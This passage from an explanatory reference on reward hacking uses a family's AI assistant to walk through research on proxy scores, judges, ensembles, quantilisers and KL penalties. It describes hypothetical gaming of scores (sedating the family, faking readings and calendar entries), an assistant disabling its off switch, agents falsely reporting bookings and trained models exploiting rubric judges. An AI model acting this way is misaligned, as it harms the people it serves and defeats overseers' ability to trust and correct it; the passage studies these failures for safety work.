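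That protection is limited, because a single error can still give the sedated week a score of 1. It then ties with the 50 perfect weeks, and the assistant has no reason to prefer any of them to sedation. The protection also depends on scores being capped at 1. If they could go higher, one error would again be enough to rank the sedated week above the perfect ones.

### A spike too thin to find

Temperatures, bedtimes and moods vary continuously, so nobody can check every state. In Cross and colleagues' continuous model, a state is a list of *n* numbers between 0 and 1. V and M are continuous, and each reaches both 0 and 1 somewhere. The test draws states at random from a probability density, and a score passes if the chance of finding an error larger than α is below β. Cross and colleagues prove that for every V and any positive α and β, however small, some catastrophic proxy passes.

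Suppose only the temperature of Kit's bedroom varies, from 10 to 30 degrees. V is 1 at 19 degrees and 0 only at 30, and the test allows errors of up to 0.1. Building a catastrophic proxy takes four steps.

1. Start from V, but lower everything above 0.95 to 0.95 and raise everything below 0.05 to 0.05. These changes are too small for the test to count.
2. Add a spike at 30 degrees that rises to 1.
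3. Add a spike at some other temperature that falls to 0, because every score in the model has to reach 0.
4. Make both spikes so thin that random samples almost never land in them.

The score now has its only maximum at the temperature Kit hates most. If the upward spike is a hundredth of a degree wide and the testers sample the range evenly, there is a 61% chance that 1,000 samples will all miss it. Ten thousand samples would almost certainly find it, but would probably miss a spike a hundred times narrower. Deliberately checking 30 degrees helps very little, because a score can be correct there and have its spike just below.

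### Some proxy is not every proxy

The continuous theorem is that, for every true goal and every such test, at least one catastrophic score passes. Not every score that passes is catastrophic, since V itself passes, and the theorem does not establish what share of the others are.

Cross and colleagues point out that their spiked score is not particularly natural, and they expect the most natural proxies to be well aligned if the test is strict. Showing that such a score exists doesn't show how probable it is. For that, they would need to know how likely training is to produce each possible score. Learned functions tend to be simple, so one could give more probability to scores with shorter descriptions. But the length of a description depends on the language, and the spiked score would be simple in a language that had a single word for it. Cross and colleagues note that the choice of language,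 formally a universal Turing machine, can make the probability of any score as large or as small as one likes.

Experiments are a better guide to how likely reward hacking is. Skalse and colleagues cite a study by Alexander Pan and colleagues, who built proxies by hand for several environments and found that optimising them led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. That rate is high, but the researchers built these proxies to study the problem. Harmful errors can also be ordinary, such as giving Ruth points for each day of revision, which would keep her from ever taking her exam.

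### How much information a safe score needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy come closer to a claim about all proxies. They observe that designers can usually repair a score once they know how it fails, but that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. So they ask how much a score must contain before a very capable agent can pursue it safely.

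In their model, the designer fixes the score before the agent learns how the world works. The agent then learns exactly what it can bring about and maximises its expected score. True value runs from −1 to 1, and pursuing an arbitrary goal usually gives a result near 0. If the expected true value of what the agent does is at least T, the score must satisfy

I ≥ (1/*p*) × D

- I is the mutual information between the true goal and the score, the number of bits about what people want that the score contains. If someone builds the score from a message of fixed length, such as a file of Ruth's choices, the message must have at least I bits.
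- T is the safety threshold. An expected value below it counts as catastrophic.
- *p* is the attainability. For each outcome, take the chance that a capable agent that tries to produce it will succeed, averaged over the worlds the agent might be in. The largest of these chances is *p*.
- D compares the threshold with a baseline B. The baseline is the average true value that the agent would produce by maximising the best score anyone could choose without knowing what people want or how the world works, plus half the standard deviation of that value. D is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability T and one that does so with probability B:

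D = T log₂(T/B) + (1 − T) log₂((1 − T)/(1 − B))

With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.01, D is 0.5 × log₂ 50 + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99), or about 2.33 bits. If attainability is one in a million, the score needs at least 2.3 million bits.

| Threshold T | Baseline B | Attainability *p* | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 in a million | 2.3 million bits |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 in a million | 210,000 bits |
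| 0.5 | 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 14 million bits |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 in a thousand | 2,300 bits |

Attainability matters so much because the designer has to plan without knowing which evenings will be possible. Suppose the trains, the weather and people's colds leave only one imaginable evening in a million possible. The assistant goes down its ranking until it reaches a possible one, so roughly the top million places need to contain enough good evenings, and each place adds about D bits.

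A computer file of 2.3 million bits is tiny, about 290 kilobytes, but that is an enormous amount of information to get from human judgements. A choice between two plans conveys at most one bit, so Ruth would have to make at least 2.3 million choices. At one every ten seconds for eight hours a day, this would take her more than two years.

Marklund and colleagues expect far larger numbers in practice. They suggest that, for an agent that maintains a company's software, specifying one outcome might take terabytes and a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. But picking out a good outcome can take far less information than specifying one completely. If one outcome in a billion is good, about 30 bits are enough. Terabytes would be necessary only if good outcomes were almost inconceivably rare.

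### Learning about one evening from another

The bound also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent. Under this assumption, knowing that the family enjoyed fish and chips on Tuesday would not help predict whether they would enjoy fish and chips with peas, so the designer can do no better than check the outcomes one at a time.

People's values have patterns, however. "Nobody wants to be woken at three in the morning" settles very many outcomes. If a 10,000-bit description fully determined V, no score could contain more than 10,000 bits of information about V, so a requirement of 2.3 million bits could not apply.

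Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and partly address it. They group outcomes into cells, where all outcomes in a cell have the same value and the values of different cells are independent. The same bound then holds, with *p* now the chance of reaching a cell rather than a single outcome. They argue that this may not reduce the requirement. If similar outcomes are always possible or impossible together, a cell is no easier to reach than any one of its members, and *p* stays at one in a million.

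The requirement depends heavily on that condition. Suppose a cell contains a million outcomes, and each independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being possible. The chance that at least one is possible is 63%. If every cell is like this, and the agent can reliably produce any outcome that is possible, the requirement falls from 2.3 million bits to fewer than four.

Household alternatives often fail separately. If the shop has no fish, it probably has chicken. An agent that pursues outcomes nobody has ever produced may find that large groups of them are impossible for the same reason, so the bound is more worrying in that case. Marklund and colleagues say their cells are unlikely ever to describe real values exactly, and they leave other kinds of generalisation to future work. The theorem also applies only when nobody revises the score and the agent is capable enough to find its maximum.

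### Scores without bad states

Some proxies are demonstrably safe. Suppose M is on the same scale as V and never differs from it by more than α in any state the assistant can reach. Let *s*\* be the best reachable state and *ŝ* the one with the highest score. Then

V(*ŝ*) ≥ M(*ŝ*) − α ≥ M(*s*\*) − α ≥ V(*s*\*) − 2α

The middle step holds because *ŝ* has the highest score. If the score is never wrong by more than 5 points out of 100, the state that maximises it is at most 10 points worse for the family than the best available state.

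A spike of any width violates this condition. Cross's summary of the research, *When is Unlimited Optimization Catastrophic?*, confirms that limiting the error in every state excludes the worst proxies. Cross doubts that anyone could guarantee such a limit, because a change to the score in one tiny region can push the error past it. This objection is serious for an agent that can rearrange the world, but much weaker for a thermostat with five settings, since the family can try each of them for a week.

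A family can also make the bad states unavailable. If the assistant can only choose from an approved list of shopping baskets, and every basket on the list is acceptable, even a badly wrong score can't lead it to order an unacceptable one. The family might get a dull week of meals, but the assistant couldn't order a sleep aid. Someone has to approve the list, which is easier for groceries than for messages to Owen's mother.

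A score can safely leave out something important if what it measures cannot rise far unless the omitted part rises too. In the earlier example where calm *x* could exceed autonomy by at most 4, autonomy is at least *x* − 4, so true value is at least 2*x* − 4. Any state with a calm of 8 therefore has a value of at least 12, the household's starting value. If the family counts a calm of 8 as success and a value below 12 as bad, no bad state scores well, although the score ignores autonomy. Neth's example of a proxy that leads to the best feasible state shows that a subset proxy can be safe even without such a link, if the attribute it measures is the better use of the resources.

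### The strongest claim that survives

Every measurable proxy fails if the assistant can bring about a bad state and also make the watches, the speaker and the Sunday answers show whatever it likes, without making that state any better. A score calculated from readings and ratings must give the same number to any two states that produce the same readings and ratings. The assistant can therefore give the bad state the readings and ratings of a very successful week, and it will score just as well. This is true of any formula that a successful week can score well on, and adding indicators doesn't help if the assistant controls those too.

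Few assistants have that much control, and without it the results don't show that every proxy has a bad state that scores well, that most do, or that harm is the default. Maier and colleagues are right that designers normally can't tell in advance whether the errors have thin or heavy tails, but not knowing which case applies is not evidence that the bad one does.

The results do support the claim that high average accuracy is not enough to show that a score is safe to maximise. A score may agree with true value in almost every state that anyone samples and still be highest in the worst state of all. Showing that it is safe also requires a reason to believe either that the score is nearly right in every state the assistant can reach, or that something about the household or the assistant's options keeps bad states from scoring well.

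## Building a score that is harder to satisfy badly

Ruth, Owen and Kit can make it harder for a bad week to score well, though they may never be able to prove that their score is safe. To compare the possible fixes, suppose the good week's 226 points consist of 77 for health, 61 for calm and 88 for satisfaction.

### More indicators, floors and the worst indicator

If a school's result depends half on reading and half on arithmetic, then science, art and physical education don't affect it. Manheim (2020) uses this example in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* to argue that even a crude measure of a neglected subject helps, because it reduces the pressure to cut that subject.

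The family could add the WHO-5 questionnaire, or use the calendar to measure the time each person spends with people outside the household. Suppose outside contact scores 75 in the good week and 5 in the sedated week, when the calendar is empty. It scores 80 in the silent week, because Kit stays out as much as she can.

| Score | Good | Silent | Sedated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the original three | 226 | 252 | 257 |
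| Sum with the WHO-5 | 298 | 320 | 309 |
| Sum with outside contact | 301 | 332 | 262 |
| Same, with a minimum of 40 on each part | 301 | 332 | rejected |
| Lowest of the original three | 61 | 72 | 70 |
| Lowest of the four | 61 | 72 | 5 |

Including the WHO-5 in the score narrows the sedated week's lead over the good week but doesn't remove it. Including outside contact does, because contact falls much further under sedation than the WHO-5 score. The silent week scores higher than the good week under every rule in the table because its members are healthy, quiet and busy. Only an indicator of whether people dare to disagree would lower its score.

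A new indicator also gives the assistant something new to game. If the score measures contact by calendar entries, the assistant can raise it by inviting the neighbours round while the family dozes. Manheim warns that extra measures achieve little if people can exploit them all in the same way. Testing pupils in more subjects, for example, doesn't help if they cheat in tests. Adding a second pulse reading to the family's score would be a similar mistake, because the assistant could game both readings in the same way.

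With a minimum level, or floor, no gain elsewhere can make up for a shortfall. Setting a floor also requires less knowledge than setting a weight. In the earlier example of calm and autonomy, suppose the family can't say how much calm a point of autonomy is worth, but can tell when autonomy falls below some level *b*. An assistant that maximises calm while keeping autonomy at or above *b* ends with autonomy at *b* and calm at √(100 − *b*²). A floor of 3 gives a true value of 12.5, slightly better than the 12 the household started with. Any floor between about 2.3 and 9.7 leaves the family at least as well off as it began, so a rough guess is enough.

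But a floor gives the assistant no reason to do better than the minimum. Manheim cites the safety specialist Steven Shorrock, who observed that a limit tends to become a target. After regulators capped airline crews' working hours, airlines tried to schedule crews as close to the cap as possible. The assistant could meet a family's floor on weekly contact by sedating everyone from Monday to Thursday and filling the weekend with visits.

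Scoring by the worst indicator goes further, because the score rises only when the lowest indicator rises. The sedated week then gets a low score if some indicator registers the problem. With only the original three indicators, however, the good week ranks last because of the argument about Kit's curfew. A broken sensor can also hold the score down. If Kit's watch stops recording and her activity reads as zero, nothing else the assistant does that week can improve it.

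### Measures kept out of the score

The family could instead keep the WHO-5 out of the score and fill it in on paper, where the assistant can't see it, so the assistant has no incentive to raise the result. Ruth would score 52 in the sedated fortnight and 72 in a good one, a gap of about twice the questionnaire's typical error. The silent fortnight would score 68, which would not stand out. A better check for silence would be whether Kit has recently told her parents something they didn't want to hear.

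Manheim recommends using many measures as feedback, without attaching rewards to them. He compares them to a noise from a car engine, which rarely identifies the fault but is very useful for noticing that there is one.

But keeping a measure separate is hard. Researchers developed England's phonics check for six-year-olds to find children at risk of reading difficulties, and the government soon used it to judge schools and teachers. A family can also turn a check into a target without meaning to. Suppose Ruth asks for a new plan each time one fails the check. If each bad plan has a 10% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of twenty passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

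Another option is to keep the measure secret. People can't game a measure they don't know about, but Manheim points out that they must understand the goal some other way, or the rewards will seem arbitrary. People can also work out a secret measure, because each reward is a clue to what earned it. An assistant that receives a score every week could learn the hidden formula from the scores alone.

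The family could also choose the weights after the week ends. The assistant then can't aim at them in advance, but feedback comes later and the choice may be unfair. Owen, for instance, could drop whichever measure made him look bad. Manheim suggests limiting this discretion to part of the score and having someone with no stake in the decision make it.

Random changes are fairer, but they may not change what a planner does. Suppose the family leaves out one of the three original parts at random each week. If calm is left out, the good week scores one point higher than the sedated week. If either health or satisfaction is left out, the sedated week scores higher. On average, both the good week and the sedated week keep two thirds of their full scores, so an assistant that maximises the expected score still chooses sedation.

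Randomly varying the criteria can help against a system that learns habits from particular ones. *Rubric Dropout* tested this by removing about 30% or 50% of a checklist's criteria at each training step and scoring all answers to the same question on the criteria that remained. On science questions, the largest model's gold score fell 21.5 points from its peak with a fixed checklist and 16.4 points with half the criteria removed, so most of the decline remained. On medical questions, the gold score late in training averaged 30.1 with dropout and 28.2 with the fixed checklist.

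Randomly removing criteria works less well when they overlap. If three criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed together only one time in eight. *Rubric Dropout* therefore also tried removing similar criteria as a block, which improved the results further. For the household, that would mean removing the pulse, the stress score and the count of raised voices together, since a sleep aid improves all three.

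### Several uncertain scores

A score can also indicate how reliable it is. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons, each from a different random start. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the lowest, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. Their experiment followed Gao and colleagues' design, and in one version they reversed a quarter of the preference labels because human raters often disagree at about that rate.

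When the best of up to 12,500 answers was chosen, true reward never declined with either cautious method, but it did with the mean when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods also needed a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times larger, which noticeably reduced performance.

Combining several models works only if they make different mistakes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles were more robust when their members were pretrained separately. Pretraining is the first stage, in which a model learns from general text. Even then, training exploited errors that every member shared. Chat assistants overused stock answer formats, and summarisers trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short.

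Using models from different companies doesn't solve this either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and compared their answers with the majority of 100 people. The average correlation φ between two models' errors was 0.39. By a standard formula, *k* such judges are worth

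*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent ones. Nine are worth 2.2, and no number of them could be worth more than 1/φ, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that nobody can detect a shared error from the judges' scores alone. If every judge overrates an answer by 10 points, their scores are the same as if the answer were 10 points better and they had rated it correctly. Averaging reduces only the errors they don't share. Suppose each judge's error has a standard deviation of 10 and a quarter of its variance is common to all of them. Averaging five judges' scores reduces the standard deviation of the error to 6.3, and no number of judges can reduce it below 5.

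Five models of Ruth's approval might score the sedated week differently because it is so unlike any week she has rated. A penalty for disagreement would then protect the family. But if all five have learned from ordinary Saturdays that quiet is good, they will all give the sedated week a very high score. A check from outside the ensemble, such as the paper questionnaire, could reveal the mistake.

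### Treating the stated score as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) has the machine infer what goal would have led someone to write its score. In the paper's example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks about lava, so her score is not a reliable guide to how the robot should treat it. A goal that strongly penalises lava would have led to the same behaviour on the maps she had in mind, so the robot should treat that goal as equally plausible.

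The method takes three steps.

1. Assume that people tend to write scores that work well in the situations they are thinking of. The probability of a stated score, given a true goal, is proportional to e^(β*u*), where *u* is the average true value of the behaviour the score would produce in those situations. A larger β means a more competent designer.
2. Use Bayes' rule to work backwards from the stated score to a probability for each possible goal.
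3. Choose the plan whose result is best under the least favourable of the plausible goals.

Suppose Ruth wrote the family's score with calendars and groceries in mind. She may want calm however it comes about, or only calm among people who are awake. Both goals lead to the same plans when nobody is considering sedatives, so the assistant can't tell from her score which one she meant. The sedated week is worth 257 points under the first goal and, say, 60 under the second, while the good week is worth 226 under both. The third step rejects sedation because its lower value, 60, is less than 226. An assistant that maximised the average would still choose sedation if it gave the first goal a 90% probability, since the average would be 237. The assistant therefore needs to be cautious as well as uncertain about Ruth's goal.

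In simulations, robots using inverse reward design entered lava less often than robots that took the score literally, even when they had no sensor for lava. Both kinds of robot did worse when a classifier first sorted the terrain into the familiar types. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target, which misled the literal robots. The robots using inverse reward design had to infer the possible goals from behaviour planned on the sorted terrain, which made it harder to estimate how uncertain those goals were.

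A cautious system can also avoid good options because they are unfamiliar. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava. The family's assistant might likewise never suggest a choir or a canal holiday. The method also works only if the possibilities it considers include a reasonable approximation to the true goal.

The method also does little to correct mistakes about familiar situations. Families can fall silent without software causing it, so silence was possible in the situations Ruth had in mind. If her score rewards silence in those situations, the assistant will treat that as some evidence that she approves of it. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) extends the method by having the system propose new situations to the designer. The system could expose the mistake by asking Ruth how she would feel about a week in which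 nobody complained, provided she recognises the problem.

### Letting a language model judge

All these repairs build the score from readings and ratings. One could object that this is no longer necessary, because current language models understand what people mean by wellbeing. Any of them would recognise that a drugged family with an empty calendar is not thriving. A family could instead write down a few principles and let a model judge each week by them.

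This addresses several of the earlier difficulties. Ruth would need more than two years to supply 2.3 million bits, and a model learns far more than that about human values from text. A model can also detect a problem that nobody created an indicator for.

Developers already train models this way. A judge model grades an answer against each criterion in a rubric, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met, with credit for avoiding anything the rubric lists as undesirable. A household rubric might give 2 points for enough sleep, 3 if everyone can complain safely, 3 if everyone has something interesting to do and 2 if nobody takes a drug to stay quiet. A judge who knew all the facts would give the good week 10 out of 10, the silent week 7 and the sedated week at most 5.

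A real judge has only records, and the assistant writes many of them. Nobody complained during the silent week, so its records contain no case of someone being punished for complaining. A careless judge could take that as proof that complaining is safe.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that judges often make this kind of mistake. They trained a language model on medical and science questions, using rewards from either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three leading models from different companies checked the results but played no part in training. At each checkpoint, the researchers counted how many newly credited criteria all three checkers rejected.

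| Judge during training | Undeserved new credit, medical | Undeserved new credit, science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Judges gave undeserved credit in three ways, each about equally often. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, treated unstated points as stated, or accepted something merely on the same topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

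Using a better judge did not fix the rubric. After medical training with the strong judge, the three checkers preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they applied the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without it. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric's weight was for including something, and only 9% concerned errors or unwanted content. It is easier to list what a good answer or a good week should include than to list all the ways it could go wrong.

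These results partly support the objection, because the checkers recognised the decline when they judged without the rubric. But nobody was training a model to score well on those judgements. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise, and hacking as training that increases the bias. A judge that understands wellbeing starts with less bias, but training can still exploit the bias that remains. Mahmoud and colleagues' main experiments used a small model and one training run for each setup, and their checkers may share errors. Both judges and the models trained against them have improved since then.

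Judges of AI agents have a similar weakness. They may pass an agent that confirms a customer's identity, explains its plan and politely announces a booking that never went through. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues had a small model judge records of agents' attempts and checked its verdicts against what had happened (*Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, 2026). The model passed 17.3% of failed attempts with a generic rubric and 11.5% with a rubric developed from examples of known success and failure. The difference is only three attempts, so this is weak evidence for the method, but it suggests that a family might improve a judge by developing its rubric from examples that include past weeks that looked fine at the time and turned out badly. *RubricArmor* (2026) also proposes repairing defects in a rubric before training begins.

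Existing benchmarks also rely heavily on model judges. According to Mahmoud and colleagues, HealthBench scores 5,000 medical conversations against criteria written by doctors. The Flourishing AI Benchmark, which the technology company Gloo introduced in 2025, is closer to the family's goal. It has 1,229 questions on seven areas, including relationships, health, meaning and faith. Language models grade the open-ended answers, and the overall score is the geometric mean of the area scores. The best of the first 28 models tested scored 72 out of 100.

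Both benchmarks grade what an AI system writes, not how it affects the person who reads it. An assistant could give excellent advice about friendship when tested and still leave Kit with nothing on her calendar. Measuring its effect on her would require following people over time, as the trials of sycophantic AI and personal advice did.

### Promoting power instead of wellbeing

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes an AI system that would promote people's power instead of measuring their wellbeing. Power here means the ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals, and the system would not try to learn which goals people actually have.

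For each goal *g* a person might have, the system estimates the probability *p*(*g*) that they would achieve it if they tried, given their limited knowledge, their mistakes and other people's behaviour. Their power, in bits, is

W = log₂ Σ *p*(*g*)²

If Kit can reliably bring about either of two outcomes, she has log₂ 2, or 1 bit. The score squares probabilities so that reliable options count for more. If she can choose among four outcomes but has only a 50% chance of achieving whichever she chooses, she has log₂(4 × ¼), or 0 bits.

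In a small simulated world, a robot using this measure fetched a key, unlocked a door and moved out of a person's way in all five training runs, although it had no information about where the person wanted to go. The measure also scores the sedated week close to zero, because people who can barely stay awake can achieve very little.

The silent week scores much better because every goal counts equally, whether or not anyone cares about it. Suppose Kit can reliably choose among 64 ways to spend an evening, which gives her 6 bits. If she loses the eight that require speaking frankly to her father, she still has 5.8 bits, and eight new television channels could bring her back to 6.

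The measure can also rise when one person is sacrificed for the others. To discourage this, Heitzig and Potham have each person contribute −2^(−W) to the total, where W is that person's power in bits, so that an increase counts most for people with little power. They show that taking away someone's last choice between two options, which lowers their power from 1 bit to 0, can't be offset by any gain for another person who already has at least 1 bit.

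That protection fails in a family of three. If everyone has 1 bit, the total is −1.5. If Kit drops to 0 while Ruth and Owen each rise to 3 bits, the total rises to −1 − ⅛ − ⅛, or −1.25. Changing each contribution to −2^(−ξW), with ξ at least log₂ 3 (about 1.6), would restore the protection for three people, but larger groups would need a higher ξ. The problem is easy to miss when there is only one user, and *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) notes that earlier research on helping people without knowing their goals mostly studied one assistant and one person.

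Heitzig and Potham list other unwanted incentives. The assistant might give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them achieve more goals. It might disable its own off switch if it rated its own usefulness highly enough. The score also counts people as powerful when they can do a great deal only with the assistant's help, so the family could forget how to cook or settle an argument without lowering the score. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the assistant plan as if it might break down at any time, which would give it an incentive to keep people capable without it.

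The system estimates power using its own model of the world, and Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce a convenient but inaccurate model. They call for independent attempts to find faults in the whole approach. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) develops the theory further, but still treats it as a working hypothesis that such a system could be both safe and useful.

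Some people also want fewer options. When Ruth commits to her nursing course, she gives up many ways to spend her evenings. An assistant that promotes her power would support the course only if it predicted that the qualification would open up enough later choices to make up for the ones she lost. If she were studying poetry for its own sake, the assistant might advise her to keep her evenings free.

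## Limiting how hard the score is pursued

Ruth, Owen and Kit can also leave their score as it is and have the assistant pursue it less hard. This can help even with a fault nobody has noticed, such as the high marks for silence, because silent weeks are rare until the assistant selects strongly for points.

### Picking at random from the best plans

A quantiliser picks at random from the best-scoring fraction *q* of ordinary actions instead of taking the single best. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, proposed it in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it as a compromise between a human and a maximiser. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) defines it exactly. Applying it to the household takes four steps.

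1. Write down a base distribution D, which gives the probability of each plan under ordinary behaviour. Here that means the plans Ruth and Owen would make themselves.
2. Rank the plans by score.
3. Starting from the top, keep plans until their probabilities add up to *q*.
4. Pick one of the kept plans at random, in proportion to its original probability.

The last step divides the probability of each kept plan by *q*, and every other plan gets a probability of 0. If Q(*a*) is the chance that the quantiliser picks plan *a*, then Q(*a*) is at most D(*a*)/*q*. Now let *h*(*a*) be the harm that plan *a* does, which is never negative. Then

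Σ Q(*a*)*h*(*a*) ≤ Σ (D(*a*)/*q*)*h*(*a*) = (1/*q*) Σ D(*a*)*h*(*a*)

The expected harm is at most 1/*q* times that of ordinary behaviour. This limit doesn't depend on the score or the kind of harm, so it also covers harms nobody has thought of.

With *q* = 0.05, the limit is 20 times. If the base distribution is the earlier mix of household weeks (80% ordinary, 19.5% good, 0.4% silent and 0.1% sedated), the top 5% consists of all the sedated and silent weeks plus some of the good ones.

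| *q* | Good weeks | Silent or sedated weeks | Average M | Average V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary behaviour) | 19.5% | 0.5% | 197 | 64.7 |
| 0.2 | 97.5% | 2.5% | 227 | 83.5 |
| 0.05 | 90% | 10% | 229 | 78.8 |
| 0.01 | 50% | 50% | 240 | 54.0 |
| 0.005 | 0% | 100% | 253 | 23.0 |

At *q* = 0.05, bad weeks go from one in 200 to one in ten, the most the bound allows, because no other weeks score higher. The family is still much better off than before, and far better off than with a maximiser, which would sedate them every week. But the family can't find the best *q* this way in real life, because doing so requires knowing V.

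### When ordinary behaviour is already risky

The bound is a multiple of the ordinary risk, and for a quantiliser with *q* = 0.05 the multiple is 20. If one ordinary weekly plan in a thousand puts somebody in hospital, the quantiliser could raise that to one in 50, or about one a year. If the ordinary risk is 5% or more, the assistant could choose a harmful plan every time without exceeding the bound. Even tiny risks matter for a disaster as bad as a fatal fire. An ordinary risk of one in a million per week could become one in 50,000, which adds up to about 2% over twenty years.

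Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee further. Suppose the calmest 5% of ordinary days are the ones with an empty calendar, and a week of them would leave everyone isolated. If the days are independent, seven empty ones in a row happen about once in 1.3 billion ordinary weeks. An assistant that quantilises each day separately with *q* = 0.05 picks an empty day every time, so isolation becomes certain. Quantilising whole weeks would restore the factor of 20, but the family would need to know how likely each possible week is. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games.

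The guarantee also covers only hidden harm. Carey supposes that true value is the score plus a hidden part. If the hidden part can be bad but not good, and lowers the true value of ordinary behaviour by *k* on average, then a quantiliser's true value is at least its average score minus *k*/*q*. Taylor proved that no other method gives a better guarantee in that case. But if the hidden part can be arbitrarily good or bad, only copying ordinary behaviour has any guarantee. For example, Owen's long calls to his mother might earn no points but make up for much that goes wrong elsewhere, and a quantiliser could drop the calls while keeping the problems they made up for.

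Carey tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks, each with a deliberately poor score. One task rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and a maximiser learned to fall over. The quantilisers, which learned from people's attempts at the tasks, beat the maximiser on all three. The quantiliser with *q* = 0.01 also did substantially better than simply copying people on the hopping task, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than copying on the other two. One of those was a pinball game, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. A likely difficulty is that a small *q* leaves little to learn from. If the family had records of 100 weeks, the top 5% would be only five weeks.

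### A penalty for leaving ordinary behaviour

AI developers more often use a KL penalty. They choose a trusted policy, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning, and train the new policy to maximise

average score − β × (KL divergence from the trusted policy)

A larger β keeps the new policy closer to the trusted one. Marklund and colleagues show that the best policy under this rule multiplies the trusted probability of each action by e^(M/β) and rescales. This is the Boltzmann optimiser from the beginning of this reference with *k* = 1/β, so the first table of the household's weeks also shows the effect of a KL penalty.

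With the KL rule, no choice of β raises average V above about 72.5, whereas a quantiliser with *q* = 0.2 reaches 83.5. The quantiliser ignores differences in score among the plans it keeps, but the KL rule still favours sedation over a good week because sedation scores 31 points more.

A KL penalty works much better when a bad option outscores the others by only a little. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers.

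| Answer | Ordinary probability | True acceptability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

A maximiser always gives C, the worst answer. With a penalty weight of 0.02, the model instead gives A about 90% of the time, because C's 0.02 lead in score is too small to make up for its rarity. Average acceptability rises from 0.74 to 0.85.

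Heavy-tailed errors can make the penalty ineffective because KL divergence increases very little when a rare plan becomes more likely but stays rare. Suppose scores have no upper limit and a faulty forecast gives one plan a million points. If the assistant raises the probability of that plan from one in a million to one in a thousand, the average score rises by about 1,000, but the KL divergence is only about 0.006, compared with 3 for a quantiliser with *q* = 0.05. The policies in the earlier "catastrophic Goodhart" result can get arbitrarily high scores in this way while doing no good.

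Capping each plan's score prevents this, and the family's maximum of 300 is already such a cap. Capping only the average is worse than having no cap. Kwa and colleagues point out that once the average is near its cap, the policy gains most by reducing its KL divergence, so it returns to ordinary behaviour plus a rare absurd plan. Their attack on a reward model, described earlier, found nothing that dangerous. Using the highest-scoring text it found 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of more than 13.

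Experiments with language models give mixed results even without such extreme scores. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tried penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 when training against a judge model that was easy to fool. A better judge detected similar reward hacking at every weight. In *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), an automatic checker accepted some wrong answers, but training was already making those answers rarer. A strong penalty held the model to its original mix of right and wrong answers, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%.

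*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) explains why no penalty of this kind can be relied on to remove errors selectively. Suppose a checker accepts two groups of answers, one right and one wrong. If the right group were wrong and the wrong group right, the checker would still accept both, and the training record would look the same. Any adjustment based on that record that made wrong answers rarer in the first case would therefore make right answers rarer in the second. A penalty limits how far a policy moves, but someone has to check whether the answers are right to find out which direction is better.

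### Penalising where the actions lead

A policy can also stay close to ordinary behaviour in every action and still lead to a very unusual outcome. Kit's parents, Ruth and Owen, sometimes turn down an invitation on her behalf. An assistant that turns down slightly more invitations behaves almost as they do, but after a year Kit's friends may have stopped inviting her.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan) therefore penalises changes in how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there, rather than changes in the actions alone. It also replaces KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, χ². For each state and action, the probability under the new policy is divided by the probability under the trusted one, and χ² is the average of this ratio under the new policy, minus 1. If the new policy makes a state and action a thousand times more common, χ² uses the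 full ratio of 1,000, while KL divergence uses its logarithm, about 6.9.

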